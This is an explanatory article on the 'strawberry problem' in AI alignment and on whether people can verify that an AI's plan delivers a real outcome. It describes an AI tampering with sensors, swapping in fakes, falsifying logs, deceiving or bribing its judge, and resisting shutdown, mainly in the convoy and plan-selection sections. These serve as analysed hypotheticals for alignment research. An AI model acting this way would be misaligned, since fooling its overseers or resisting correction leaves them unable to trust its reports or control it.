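# The strawberry-on-a-plate problem: checking whether an AI's plan really achieves its physical outcome

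## What is the strawberry problem?

The strawberry problem is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The task is to put a strawberry on a plate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began using strawberry tasks in 2016 to ask whether anyone could get a very capable AI to pursue even such a simple goal. In December 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, used the task to ask whether people can evaluate an AI's plan. The AI proposes a plan, and people have to work out whether it will put a real strawberry on the plate or only something they would mistake for one.

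The problem is unrelated to counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models were notorious for getting wrong. It also differs from the strawberry-picking robot in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). That robot learned to fling red things at light sources, and it illustrates a system that has picked up the wrong goal in training.

### A plan, a camera and a judge

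Suppose an AI controls a robot arm in a kitchen. A webcam faces a plate on the table, and someone in the next room watches the picture. That person asks the AI to give Sally a strawberry, which means putting one on her plate before she comes home.

The *intended outcome* is the state of the world that people want, rather than evidence of it. In this case, it is a real strawberry on Sally's plate. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an AI proposes or carries out to bring about a stated outcome. Here it might be to open the fridge, close the gripper around a berry and lower it onto the plate. A *sensor* is an instrument that provides information about the world, such as the webcam, which produces only a grid of coloured pixels. The *judge* looks at the evidence and decides whether the AI achieved the outcome. The person in the next room is the judge here, but a program could also do this.

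To approve or reject the plan before the arm moves, the judge needs a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what the sensors will show if the AI carries out the plan. A good predictor probably has to track more than pixels, since whether the webcam shows a patch of red in ten seconds depends on where the berry, the arm and the lamp are. But it still only forecasts a picture, and several different events in the kitchen can produce the same picture.

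| What the arm does | What is on the plate | What the webcam shows | The judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings a strawberry from the fridge | A strawberry | A strawberry | Yes |
| Brings a plastic strawberry from the toy box | A piece of plastic | A strawberry | Yes |
| Holds a photograph of a strawberry up to the lens | Nothing | A strawberry | Yes |
| Brings a strawberry but knocks the webcam over | A strawberry | The ceiling | No |

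The plastic berry is a *fake*, an object that produces the same observations as a strawberry without being one. Holding up the photograph is *sensor tampering*, which means making cameras or other instruments show an outcome that did not occur. A judge who suspects a fake can add a kitchen scale or have someone cut the berry open. Adding instruments helps less against tampering, because a plan could interfere with those too.

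A cleverer judge is not enough if a real strawberry and a plastic one produce the same sensor report. Let *w* be a state of the world and *o(w)* be everything the sensors report in that state. The judge sees only the report, so the verdict is a function *J* of *o(w)*. Suppose the sensors report the same thing in a world *w* with a real strawberry on the plate and a world *w′* with a plastic one. Then *o(w)* = *o(w′)*, so *J(o(w))* = *J(o(w′))*, and any judge who accepts the real strawberry on this evidence also accepts the plastic one. To tell them apart, the judge needs better sensors or another source of information, such as the plan itself or the internal workings of the predictor.

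In Sally's kitchen, a person can judge the plan by reading it, without a webcam. A plan that begins "open the toy box" clearly will not end with a strawberry. The problem becomes hard when the plan is too long or too strange for a person to follow, and ARC's version includes that difficulty.

### Conveying "strawberry" to an AI (2016)

Yudkowsky first worked on this problem in a group of pages for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Goal-concept identification*, which he last updated on 15 April 2016, he asked how to convey to an artificial general intelligence a goal such as "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either".

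He defined the question narrowly. He wanted a local concept that separates edible strawberries from plastic ones and nontoxic from poisonous ones, and that would serve for the task "just give Sally a strawberry". He left the problem of an AI that mugs somebody for a strawberry to another page, along with side effects in general and the whole of human values. In the summary that survives in an archived copy, *identify goal concept*, he also set aside verifying that a plan uses only methods people have approved in advance. He didn't want to debate what the word "strawberry" ought to mean, because he supposed people have a good enough sense of that, "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it".

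Paul Christiano, who later worked on the problem at ARC, thought even this was underspecified. In the comments on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, he doubted that anyone could think clearly about such questions before defining "goal" and "concept". Yudkowsky answered that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, sharply or fuzzily. For an agent that only has to meet a criterion, rather than maximise something, he said a goal concept describes the set of worlds the agent is trying to steer into. Christiano then asked whether the problem was just value learning in the special case where the values are simple, local and philosophically unproblematic. Yudkowsky more or less agreed, though he disliked using the word "value" for something as small as having a strawberry.

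On that definition, the goal in the kitchen is the set of worlds in which Sally has a real strawberry on her plate. Two companion pages explain why showing the AI examples, the obvious way to convey this set, may fail. Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that an AI with a webcam receives pixels as input, not strawberries. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean an object that helped cause the pixels, but the AI may learn that the word means the arrangement of pixels itself. An AI that learned the pixel meaning could meet its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

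Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* adds human judges to the problem. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of the webcam. A second person watches and presses a button whenever they think there is a strawberry there, and the AI learns from these presses as labels. Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, takes it for a strawberry and presses the button. The teachers want to point the AI to the strawberry, in the middle of this chain, but they can only point with the button at the end.

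Several concepts fit such labels: strawberries, things that come from strawberry farms, things that make the second person believe in a strawberry, and anything that pushes the button down. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would favour the concepts nearest the button, because they predict the labels better. For example, the second person might slip on a banana peel, hit the button by accident and label a scarf as a strawberry. A theory of what moves the button accounts for that label, but a theory of strawberries does not. An AI that had learned the button concept could satisfy it with a realistic plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Running such a trial would not expose the mistake, since the button would go down and the label would come back positive. Yudkowsky also does not think that adding a third person with an override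 would be enough, because the AI could model and manipulate that person too.

The argument depends on the learner understanding people and buttons well enough to use them in its predictions. Yudkowsky expected the problem to begin only at that point, and he did not consider it hopeless. Among other things, he suggested training methods that limit the complexity of the learned strawberry concept so that it cannot include a model of the judge's psychology.

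### Two identical strawberries (2018)

The plate first appeared in May 2016, when Yudkowsky (2016) asked in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University, whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". This question assumes that the preferences can be written down, which was the hard part of the Arbital question. The word "safely" also brings back the side effects that he had put aside on Arbital.

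Most people who mention the strawberry problem mean a more demanding task. Its earliest dated statement appears to be in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, a conversation transcript that MIRI posted on 28 February 2018. Yudkowsky gives the task there as "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". He introduces it with "The way I sometimes put it", so he had probably used it before. He then adds that the two strawberries must be on a plate and that the AI must not destroy the universe in the process.

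Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, used a more recent wording in which the AI must place the two matching strawberries on a plate "and then do nothing else". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that the copying shows that the AI is capable, the choice of strawberries shows that people can direct it, and the stopping shows that it is corrigible, meaning roughly that people can still correct it or shut it down.

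Duplicating a strawberry is a much larger problem than the one in the Arbital pages. The AI has to invent biotechnology, and everything it does to the rest of the world along the way counts towards success or failure. But neither Yudkowsky's wording nor Soares's includes the judge from the kitchen example, or any way to establish that the cells of the two strawberries match.

### Checking a proposed plan (2022)

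ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from December 2022, is mostly about a world much simpler than ours, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Imaginary scientists try to recognise a moving pattern in the grid from the readings of two sensors. The strawberry appears near the end, as an example of what the same approach should achieve in a world with real physics. This approach is part of ARC's work on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about the world when the sensors do not show it.

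If that work succeeds, ARC wrote, people should be able to check in advance whether an AI's proposal would leave "an actual real strawberry on a particular plate". ARC made the test harder by requiring the evaluation to work for very complex plans, such as a "complicated military campaign to defend a convoy delivering the last surviving strawberry". It also has to work when a plan of similar complexity could swap in a convincing fake, or tamper with the sensors, "in a way that humans would never notice".

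With these additions, the easy answers from the kitchen no longer work. The judge cannot rely on the picture, because the fake and the tampering both produce a good one. Reading the plan no longer helps much either, because a person reading through a whole military campaign may well miss the step where the strawberry disappears. The judge still has the predictor, and ARC proposes examining why it expects observations of a strawberry and whether that reason is the normal one.

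ARC knew of the duplication task and deliberately set it aside. It thought its approach could define "identical down to the cellular level", but that doing so would be more complicated and less interesting. It considered getting a real strawberry onto a plate "more important and more similar to the kinds of subproblems we need to solve". Judging by an earlier passage of the same post, those subproblems are recognising safe and happy humans in practice, and distinguishing observations caused by actual safe humans from those caused by sensor tampering or an AI lying. Asking whether a person is really in a safe place has the same structure as asking whether a strawberry is really on a plate, while matching two sets of cells has no such obvious counterpart.

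From here on, "the strawberry problem" means ARC's version, which requires neither duplication nor Soares's condition that the AI do nothing else. An AI that made an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry would fail ARC's test, because ARC does not count the replica as a real strawberry. ARC also excludes a berry from a plant that somebody grew from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome, so strawberries that an AI manufactured with new biotechnology would presumably fail as well. A plan could pass the test despite doing terrible harm, for example if it involved a campaign that destroyed three cities but delivered a real strawberry. Whether the campaign was worth fighting is a separate question, as the mugging was on Arbital.

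## Why use a strawberry, and is it a fair test?

### What each condition tests

Each condition in the duplication task rules out an easy way of passing. If the AI only had to put a strawberry on a plate, a simple robot arm could do it, and people would learn nothing about more powerful systems from its success. In a 2018 conversation published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said he chose cellular copying because an AI would have to invent new technology to do it, although the result is clearly physically possible.

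An AI with such technology could make many things besides strawberries, so Soares thinks it matters that the AI copies a strawberry and doesn't do something else. If it copies the strawberry because someone asked, people have chosen what the AI uses its abilities for.

Getting an AI to stop once the task is done is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky noted that an AI that cared only about the two strawberries would benefit from building more superintelligences, preventing anyone from switching it off, or putting giant fortresses around the strawberries to push the probability of success as close to 1 as possible. Even if it is 99.9% sure that both strawberries are on the plate, it can become 99.99% sure by taking more precautions, so it never has a reason to stop. Soares therefore treats stopping as a sign of corrigibility, though he allows that it could instead come from a very good grasp of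 what people intuitively mean by inaction.

A strawberry is also useful because it is morally neutral. If the task were to end poverty, a failure could mean that people had described the wrong goal, or that the AI never adopted the goal they described. Hardly anyone disagrees about what "a strawberry on a plate" means, so a failure on that task suggests that the AI didn't adopt the goal. Yudkowsky said the task doesn't sound like a trolley problem, the standard puzzle about whom to let die, but he thought it already contained 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%. Soares likewise thinks that working out how to give an AI any chosen goal is harder than working out which goal to choose.

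In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…"* (2023), Soares explains what he means by aiming. He expects the first powerful AIs to be a tangle of conflicting parts, with no slot where programmers can write in a goal. Their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve those conflicts. He thinks the hard part is to build a mind with something like a goal slot that stays stable while the AI thinks about itself. A superintelligence may eventually reorganize itself to have such a slot, but by then, Soares says, it won't let anyone change the goal.

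On this view, good behaviour in training proves little. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft. Then its abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour does not. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that nearly every kind of training rewards accurate and useful thinking, whatever the AI's goal is, while nothing comparable leads the AI to adopt the goal people wanted. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not stop them from inventing condoms.

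Soares says he is summarising this position rather than arguing for it. One commenter on his post used the same comparison against the position, noting that humans have passed on their genes far more successfully than other apes, and that noble families consciously planned for their bloodlines. How much the strawberry task matters depends a good deal on who is right. If goals learned in training carry over to a much more capable AI, duplicating a strawberry is just another instruction for it to follow.

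### Objections to the duplication task

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the same comments that even a well-aligned AI would fail the test. Such an AI would care about human life, and about 1.8 people die every second, so it would be unlikely to place two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing to prevent those deaths. If a good AI would fail, Turner reasoned, the test may be harder than the problem people have to solve in order to survive.

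Another commenter replied that the task resembles jobs people may need done. These are *pivotal acts*, actions that would end the period in which somebody could destroy the world with a badly built AI. The commenter thought the best candidates were about as difficult as the strawberry task, and for similar reasons. Soares recommends giving the first very capable AIs simple, limited goals that would end this period, and leaving the larger questions for later. On that plan, an AI that drops its instructions out of compassion has failed, because nobody has yet established that its idea of compassion is sound. This reply will only persuade someone who accepts the plan, since anyone who hopes to build an AI that shares human values from the start doesn't need it to stand idle.

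Turner also doubted that training could produce a goal like this one. He thought it would be very hard to raise a person whose main value was duplicating one strawberry, and he expected AIs to acquire their values in a similar way. He thought it would be just as unnatural for an AI to stop after completing its task. If an AI had learned to breed a puppy, the same thinking would presumably start again and lead it to breed a second, and the AI would notice that it had to stay switched on to do so. Turner suggested working on AIs that care about dogs instead, since people who care about dogs prove that such minds are possible.

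Turner took a similar view of diamonds. MIRI researchers had long illustrated the problem of aiming AI with the task of making as many diamonds as possible, which has no stopping condition. In Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the AI values diamonds above all but is not a pure diamond maximiser. Turner thought that an agent optimising a single quantity would be "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get. In his 2023 post, Soares answers proposals of this general kind by arguing that training that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts sheds little light on how to get an AI that cleanly pursues a particular objective. Both men think a clean, narrow goal is very hard to instil. Soares concludes that people have to learn how to do it, while Turner concludes that they should aim for a different kind of mind.

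A third commenter thought the words "nothing else" were impossible to define precisely, because the atoms for the new strawberry have to come from somewhere and even research done entirely in simulation uses electricity. This commenter preferred the *Wozniak test*, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. People could easily check whether the robot had affected anything outside the house.

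The answer was that Yudkowsky mainly wants the AI not to steer the large-scale state of the world. People could put the necessary materials in a room, or in a football stadium if the AI needed more space, and ask it to do the job there. This boundary works for a thought experiment, but a real examiner would still have to decide which effects outside the stadium count as large. According to the same reply, the coffee test is too easy because a coffee robot needs far less intelligence, and people can understand, oversee and verify everything it does, or even steer it by remote control.

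Duplication may also be a poor test because the difficulty could lie in the amount of work rather than in finding one great insight. A team could start with genetically identical strawberry ovules, grow the fruit apart from any plant in a tightly controlled chamber, and correct the growth of individual cells whenever the two berries began to differ. One forum commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people about a hundred years. Most of that time would go into learning a vast number of small facts about strawberries, so people might be able to give the work to weaker AIs piece by piece and inspect each result. Success would then be weak evidence that anyone can direct an AI that is too capable to supervise.

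The task can be defended in two ways. First, small differences between growing cells tend to multiply, so the patient method may need much finer control than anyone has today. Second, the task includes copying only to require capability. If copying turned out to be too easy, Yudkowsky could substitute a harder feat and keep the other conditions.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, objected to corrigibility itself. She described MIRI's approach as picking a narrow task like the strawberry and then somehow adding corrigibility. She thinks corrigibility isn't a very natural property and that people lack a clear idea of it, even informally. She would rather have the AI learn its user's preferences directly, although she knows MIRI considers this harder.

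Kosoy's method infers what users want from what they do. The danger is that the AI might change its users into people who are easier to please, or interfere with how it learns about them. To prevent this, her AI would consider only what users did before it existed, since it cannot change the past. She acknowledged that part of the programme was unfinished. For example, the AI might come to believe that it lives in a simulation run by a powerful creator, and she had not shown that her proposed filter would remove all such beliefs.

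Soares's post already contained an answer to Kosoy's proposal. He thinks it would be too difficult to make humanity's first very capable AI work out what humans value and pursue it, especially because he expects people to deploy that AI under great time pressure. Another commenter compared human values and corrigibility to two targets, a teacup and an empty swimming pool at the top of a mountain. The pool is much easier to hit, but an AI that misses it slides all the way down. Neither answer supplies the definition that Kosoy found missing, so her objection still applies to using the strawberry as an exact test.

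### Do language models already understand the request?

A language model will now answer no if asked whether a plastic strawberry would do for Sally. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) treats this kind of common sense as a reason to think alignment is easier than MIRI had suggested. Barnett separated two problems. The first is to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second is to get an AI to care about that function. He argued that MIRI had presented both as hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to solving the first.

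Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such a task, since GPT-4 generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He added that he wasn't accusing MIRI of believing that AIs would never understand human values, and that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about them.

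Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need good bearings if anyone could build it, but the bearings were never the obstacle. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he hadn't made.

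Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained the gap between prediction and preference by saying that reality "bites back" when an AI has a false belief, because its predictions fail. An AI with the wrong preferences can still predict the economy or the planets accurately. One commenter responded that training can correct preferences too, since developers can reward an AI for doing the right thing just as they can reward it for a correct prediction. That is a fair point when the people giving the rewards can tell whether the AI did the right thing, but in Sally's kitchen they can't always tell. A judge who sees only the webcam will reward the plastic strawberry as readily as the real one, and training then reinforces the mistake.

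The duplication task is also difficult because it requires an AI that limits itself. Another participant in the thread said that humans don't have the values people would most want to instil in an AI, such as corrigibility and low impact, so those values are missing from the training data. Someone replied that people do write about these ideas, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". An AI that has read about stopping could explain the instruction, but whether it would stop again depends on its preferences.

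Knowledge, motivation and verification are separate issues here. A model *knows* what a strawberry is if it can tell descriptions of real strawberries from descriptions of fakes. It is *motivated* to supply one if it uses that knowledge to choose its actions when a fake would be easier. Other people can *verify* the result if they can find out which kind of object is on the plate. GPT-4 had the knowledge, and Barnett's debate with MIRI is mostly about how much can be inferred from that about motivation. Even an AI that has the knowledge and sincerely wants to bring Sally a strawberry may leave the person in the next room unable to confirm that it did.

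To explain the problem, Barnett quoted an Arbital page that describes the ideal function as one that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. For the kitchen, let *V(w)* be 1 if the world *w* has a real strawberry on Sally's plate, and 0 if it doesn't. A language model comes close to *V* when someone describes the world to it truthfully. But the judge has only the sensor report *o(w)*. If that report fits both a real strawberry and a plastic one, the judge can't determine which is on the plate, even with a perfect *V*.

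More recent arguments have focused on motivation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also disputes one of the book's central arguments. He proposes controlling both what AIs want and what options they have, so that safety doesn't depend on their motives alone. The duplication task makes this harder, because an AI that can invent biotechnology has many options.

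Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) compared Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim. Byrnes traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently an AI acts and how closely people supervise it. He was mostly pessimistic, but suggested some approaches that might work. His distinction applies well to the strawberry problem. A language model that answers questions about fruit works under close supervision, whereas one that invents a way to copy cells would spend much of its time on work that nobody could readily correct.

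### Which objections reach ARC's version?

Most of the objections in Soares's comments apply only to duplication. ARC asks whether people can evaluate a proposed plan, which doesn't depend on the AI doing nothing afterwards. If a compassionate AI delivered the strawberry and then started a campaign against malaria, there would still be a real strawberry on the plate. ARC therefore doesn't need to define "nothing else" or corrigibility, but it does need to define "real strawberry", which raises its own difficult cases, such as a manufactured berry.

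Turner's doubts about unnatural goals don't apply to ARC's version either, since people can ask whether a plan will deliver a strawberry without knowing what the planner wants. They would still need to ask this under Kosoy's alternative. An AI that had learned Sally's preferences might well choose an honest plan, but other people would still want a way to confirm that it had learned them correctly.

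The engineering objection also applies to ARC's plan, but less strongly. The plan requires no new biotechnology, but it must be too complicated for people to check by reading it. If enough patient inspectors could follow every step of the military campaign, ARC's problem would become as manageable as the coffee test. ARC rules this out by stipulating that humans would never notice the fake or the tampering. A critic can accept that stipulation and still doubt that people will ever have to approve a plan that is so hard to check.

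Barnett's argument bears on both versions. It makes one part of ARC's task easier, because nobody has to write down by hand what separates a strawberry from a piece of plastic. It could even solve the whole problem if the AI that planned the convoy would truthfully say, when asked, whether the strawberry at the end is real. But Barnett himself wrote that an AI that merely understands what people value might lie to them or stay silent.

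## How could a plan to defend a convoy hide a fake strawberry?

If the AI that planned the convoy's defense might lie about the strawberry or stay silent, people have to rely on their instruments and on what they can work out from the plan, and both can mislead them.

### From the strawberry to the verdict

A strawberry on a plate reflects light and has weight. A camera turns the light into pixels, and a scale under the plate turns the weight into a number. A computer records both. The judge reads the record, comes to believe that there is a strawberry on the plate, and gives the verdict "real strawberry".

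An AI can produce that verdict by interfering at any link in this chain. It could put something on the plate that has the colour and weight of a strawberry. It could hold a photograph up to the camera and hide a pebble on the scale. It could feed the computer an old recording, or alter the record after the computer has stored it. It could also deceive or bribe the judge, or install a more compliant one. Every link after the interference works as usual, so nothing there looks broken.

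ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a toy world with two of these channels, light and weight. A diamond sits on a pressure plate, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push the diamond and various rocks around for 200 time steps, after which a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the world. If the robot traps the robber, the readings stay the same because the diamond is still there. But the robot could also push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate, and nobody would notice the theft. The second kind of instrument makes the deception harder, since the robot has to match both colour and weight, but both readings can still match a diamond after it has been stolen.

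The same point holds for probabilities. For any plan *a*,

P(yes | *a*) = P(yes and a strawberry | *a*) + P(yes and no strawberry | *a*).

People care about the first term on the right. If the planner's score depends only on the verdict, it depends on the sum, and a plan can raise the sum by increasing either term.

Yudkowsky made this point more generally in item 19 of *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that nobody knows how to use the tools of current training, which are loss functions, sensory inputs and rewards, to make an AI's goal refer to a particular object or event in the world. As designed, these tools only work for goals that are fairly shallow functions of the AI's sense data and rewards. For example, no known function of webcam input guarantees that people outside the webcam's view are safe whenever the webcam shows the right things. Yudkowsky considers this a fact about the environment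 rather than about any particular AI, because any picture is compatible with something lethal happening out of view.

He allows that an AI's goals could end up referring to things in the world by accident, as human goals partly do. Some critics thought this exception deserved more weight, for much the same reason Turner gave when he pointed to people who care about dogs. Another commenter answered that human values don't show how to direct a mind towards a specific thing chosen in advance. The dispute matters a great deal for building an AI that wants to deliver strawberries, but less for the judge, who is at the end of the same chain of causes whatever the AI wants.

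### Three plans for the same convoy

ARC describes the military campaign example in a single sentence, so the details below are invented. The last surviving strawberry is in a cold store on one side of a war zone, and Sally's plate is on the other. An AI commands the defending army and proposes a campaign of 40,000 orders. People must approve or reject it before the first truck leaves. Afterwards, the judge will receive a film of the plate, a reading from the scale and the convoy's log.

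Here are three campaigns that the AI might propose.

| Stage | Honest delivery | Substitution on the road | False record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army secures the bridges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decoy trucks draw enemy fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A crew repacks the cargo at a depot | The strawberry goes into a new crate | A replica goes into the new crate | The strawberry goes into a new crate |
| The last ten kilometres | A truck carries the crate to Sally | A truck carries the crate to Sally | The truck stays at the depot |
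| On the plate | A strawberry | A replica | Nothing |
| What the judge receives | A genuine film, weight and log | A genuine film and weight, and a log that leaves out the swap | A film, weight and log prepared in advance |
| Verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Perhaps a dozen of the 40,000 orders differ between these campaigns. All three need the same fuel, maps and artillery, and involve real fighting. An observer who watched the first week of the war could not tell which campaign the AI was carrying out.

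An AI that cared only about the verdict would also have good military reasons to prefer either of the two dishonest campaigns. A replica doesn't rot if the convoy spends four days behind a broken bridge, and the AI can keep a spare. With a false record, the convoy can skip the last ten kilometres of road, where an ambush is most likely.

A convoy spends days out of the judge's sight, far longer than it takes to swap in a fake strawberry. In ARC's example of a diamond in a vault, the robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, so the picture never changes.

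Some campaigns are hard to classify. ARC considers a strawberry that is smashed in transit and then carefully reconstructed to look as good as new. Its approach would probably reject this berry, because it still looks like a strawberry as a result of the reconstruction rather than the usual stability of objects. ARC adds that the answer should ideally depend on whether people would have accepted the smashed strawberry. So an evaluator would have to settle some questions about what Sally wants before reading any plan.

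### Why reading the plan may not be enough

The most obvious difficulty is length, since one person reading 40,000 orders at a minute each would need about 17 working weeks. No single order has to mention a swap. One could be for a workshop to make a model strawberry for a training exercise, another could be to send two identical crates to the depot, and a third could be to correct a mistake in the labels. Each looks reasonable by itself, and if a hundred people divided the reading, the three orders would probably go to three different readers.

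The campaign might also use means that nobody understands. *AGI Ruin* compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study it all and still not see why cold air comes out, because it depends on physical laws they have never heard of. Suppose one order is to keep the cargo in a certain vapour for six hours. The vapour might preserve the strawberry, or it might slowly replace the fruit with something that looks the same. A reader who doesn't know the chemistry can't tell which from the order.

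Delegation creates a different problem, because the swap may not appear in the plan. A large campaign leaves many decisions to officers, contractors and other AI systems. An order might read "have a local agent repack the cargo so that it passes inspection on arrival". A careful agent would deliver the strawberry, but one who had already ruined it and only wanted to get paid would deliver a replica. The plan's text is the same either way, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell which would arrive without knowing how the agent would behave.

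Deception is legitimate in a war. An honest commander would send out decoy trucks, put replicas in some of them and broadcast false reports about the route. To protect the strawberry from spies, the commander might also keep false entries in the official log and tell no driver which crate is real. Searching the plan for replicas and false records would therefore flag an honest plan too. The plans differ in whether the decoys are meant to fool the enemy or the judge, and swapping a single label at the depot can turn a decoy meant for the enemy into one that fools the judge.

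### Choosing among a million plans

The setup in ARC's 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, shows how an AI might end up proposing a dishonest campaign. People use a planning algorithm to find actions for which the predictor forecasts a future that looks good. Some of those actions could make the future look good by tampering with the cameras.

A made-up example shows how strongly this kind of search can favour tampering. Suppose there are 1,000,000 candidate plans for the convoy. Of these, 999,900 are honest, and each has a 0.6 chance of getting a yes from the judge, since the enemy may destroy the truck. The other 100 fake the strawberry's arrival by using a replica or tampering with the sensors, and each has a 0.99 chance of getting a yes. For simplicity, assume that an honest plan gets a yes exactly when the strawberry arrives.

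If someone picks a plan at random and it passes, it is almost certainly honest. On average, 599,940 honest plans and 99 faking plans would pass, so only about one in 6,000 passing plans is a faking plan. But a planner that chooses the plan most likely to pass will always choose a faking plan if it finds one, however rare they are, because a faking plan has a 0.99 chance of passing and an honest plan has a 0.6 chance.

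There are cases in between. A planner could draw a limited number of plans at random and choose the one most likely to pass.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a faking plan | Chance of a yes | Chance of a real strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 64% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 85% | 22% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | Under 0.01% |

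As the planner compares more plans, the judge approves more often, but Sally gets fewer strawberries. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would think the system was improving.

Inspection that misses even a few faking plans doesn't help much. Suppose inspectors read all the plans and remove 95 of the 100 faking ones. A plan chosen at random from those that pass will be a faking plan about once in 120,000 cases, but a planner that searches the whole pool will still choose one of the five that the inspectors missed.

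None of this requires the planner to want to deceive anyone. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* compares such a system to a genie that isn't evil but seems to look for loopholes in a wish. The genie searches for very high values of some measure, and those are often found where the measure doesn't match what people wanted. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) calls one version of this *extremal*, in which selection pushes things into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the convoy example, a yes is strong evidence that an ordinary plan is good, but if the plan is among the top-rated ones, it is strong evidence that the plan is bad.

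The example also assumes that the planner correctly predicts every plan's chance of passing. If its predictions contain errors, it will tend to choose plans that it has overestimated. Arbital describes five actions worth $10 each, which the planner can estimate to within about $2, and five worth −$20 each, for which its estimates are typically off by $100. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the planner will still choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten, because its estimate for at least one of them will usually be far too high. In the convoy case, the planner may therefore favour strange methods simply because it cannot predict their results well.

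A similar effect appears in experiments with models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that when a robot picked the highest-scoring of several candidates, adding more candidates made it more likely to pick one whose score was too optimistic. These were scoring errors rather than deliberate fakes, so the result doesn't show whether current AI systems fake outcomes.

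### When the argument fails

The outcome depends on how the best faking plan compares with the best honest one. If a single honest plan had a 0.995 chance of passing, the planner would choose it over all 100 faking plans. In reality, the honest plans would vary in their chance of passing, and some might be very good. According to Arbital, nobody has yet worked out convincingly the exact conditions under which the problem arises. It largely doesn't arise in one case Arbital mentions, where the measure and the real goal follow a joint normal distribution and rise together, because choosing the highest measured value is still the best way to get a high real value.

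Selection can even remove fakes when faking is harder than delivering. Suppose the pool contains 100,000 faking plans that each pass with probability 0.5 and 900,000 honest plans that each pass with probability 0.6. About one in twelve of the plans that pass would be a fake, but a planner that chose the plan most likely to pass would never pick one. Faking is probably harder in Sally's kitchen on most days, because taking a strawberry from the fridge is easier than making a convincing replica. In the war, faking is easier, because an honest plan has to get one fragile object past an army, while a faking plan only has to fool the judge. Someone still has to be able to make a replica that fools everyone, which ARC stipulates is possible.

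A better judge lowers the chance that a plan that fakes the outcome will pass, and people can also protect the sensors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong AI judge for training language models to answer medical and science questions. With the weak judge, its scores rose sharply while scores from a reference panel improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two stayed close. Between 15% and 28% of the new credit the strong judge gave was still undeserved, but this share did not grow during training. That is encouraging for written answers, where a stronger judge can see the same text as everyone else, but any judge checking on a strawberry is limited by what the sensors record.

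Making honest and faking plans equally likely to pass may not be enough if people also train the planner on the verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against a fixed pass-or-fail checker favours hacked answers over correct ones, even when both earn the same reward.

The planner could also search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent that does this, called a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer ranks a pool of options and picks at random from the top portion, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. In the original example, the top 1% of the million plans contains 10,000 plans, including all 100 faking ones, so the chance of picking a faking plan is 1 in 100. If the quantilizer picked from the top 0.01%, it would always pick a faking plan. People have to choose the portion without knowing how many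 faking plans are in the pool.

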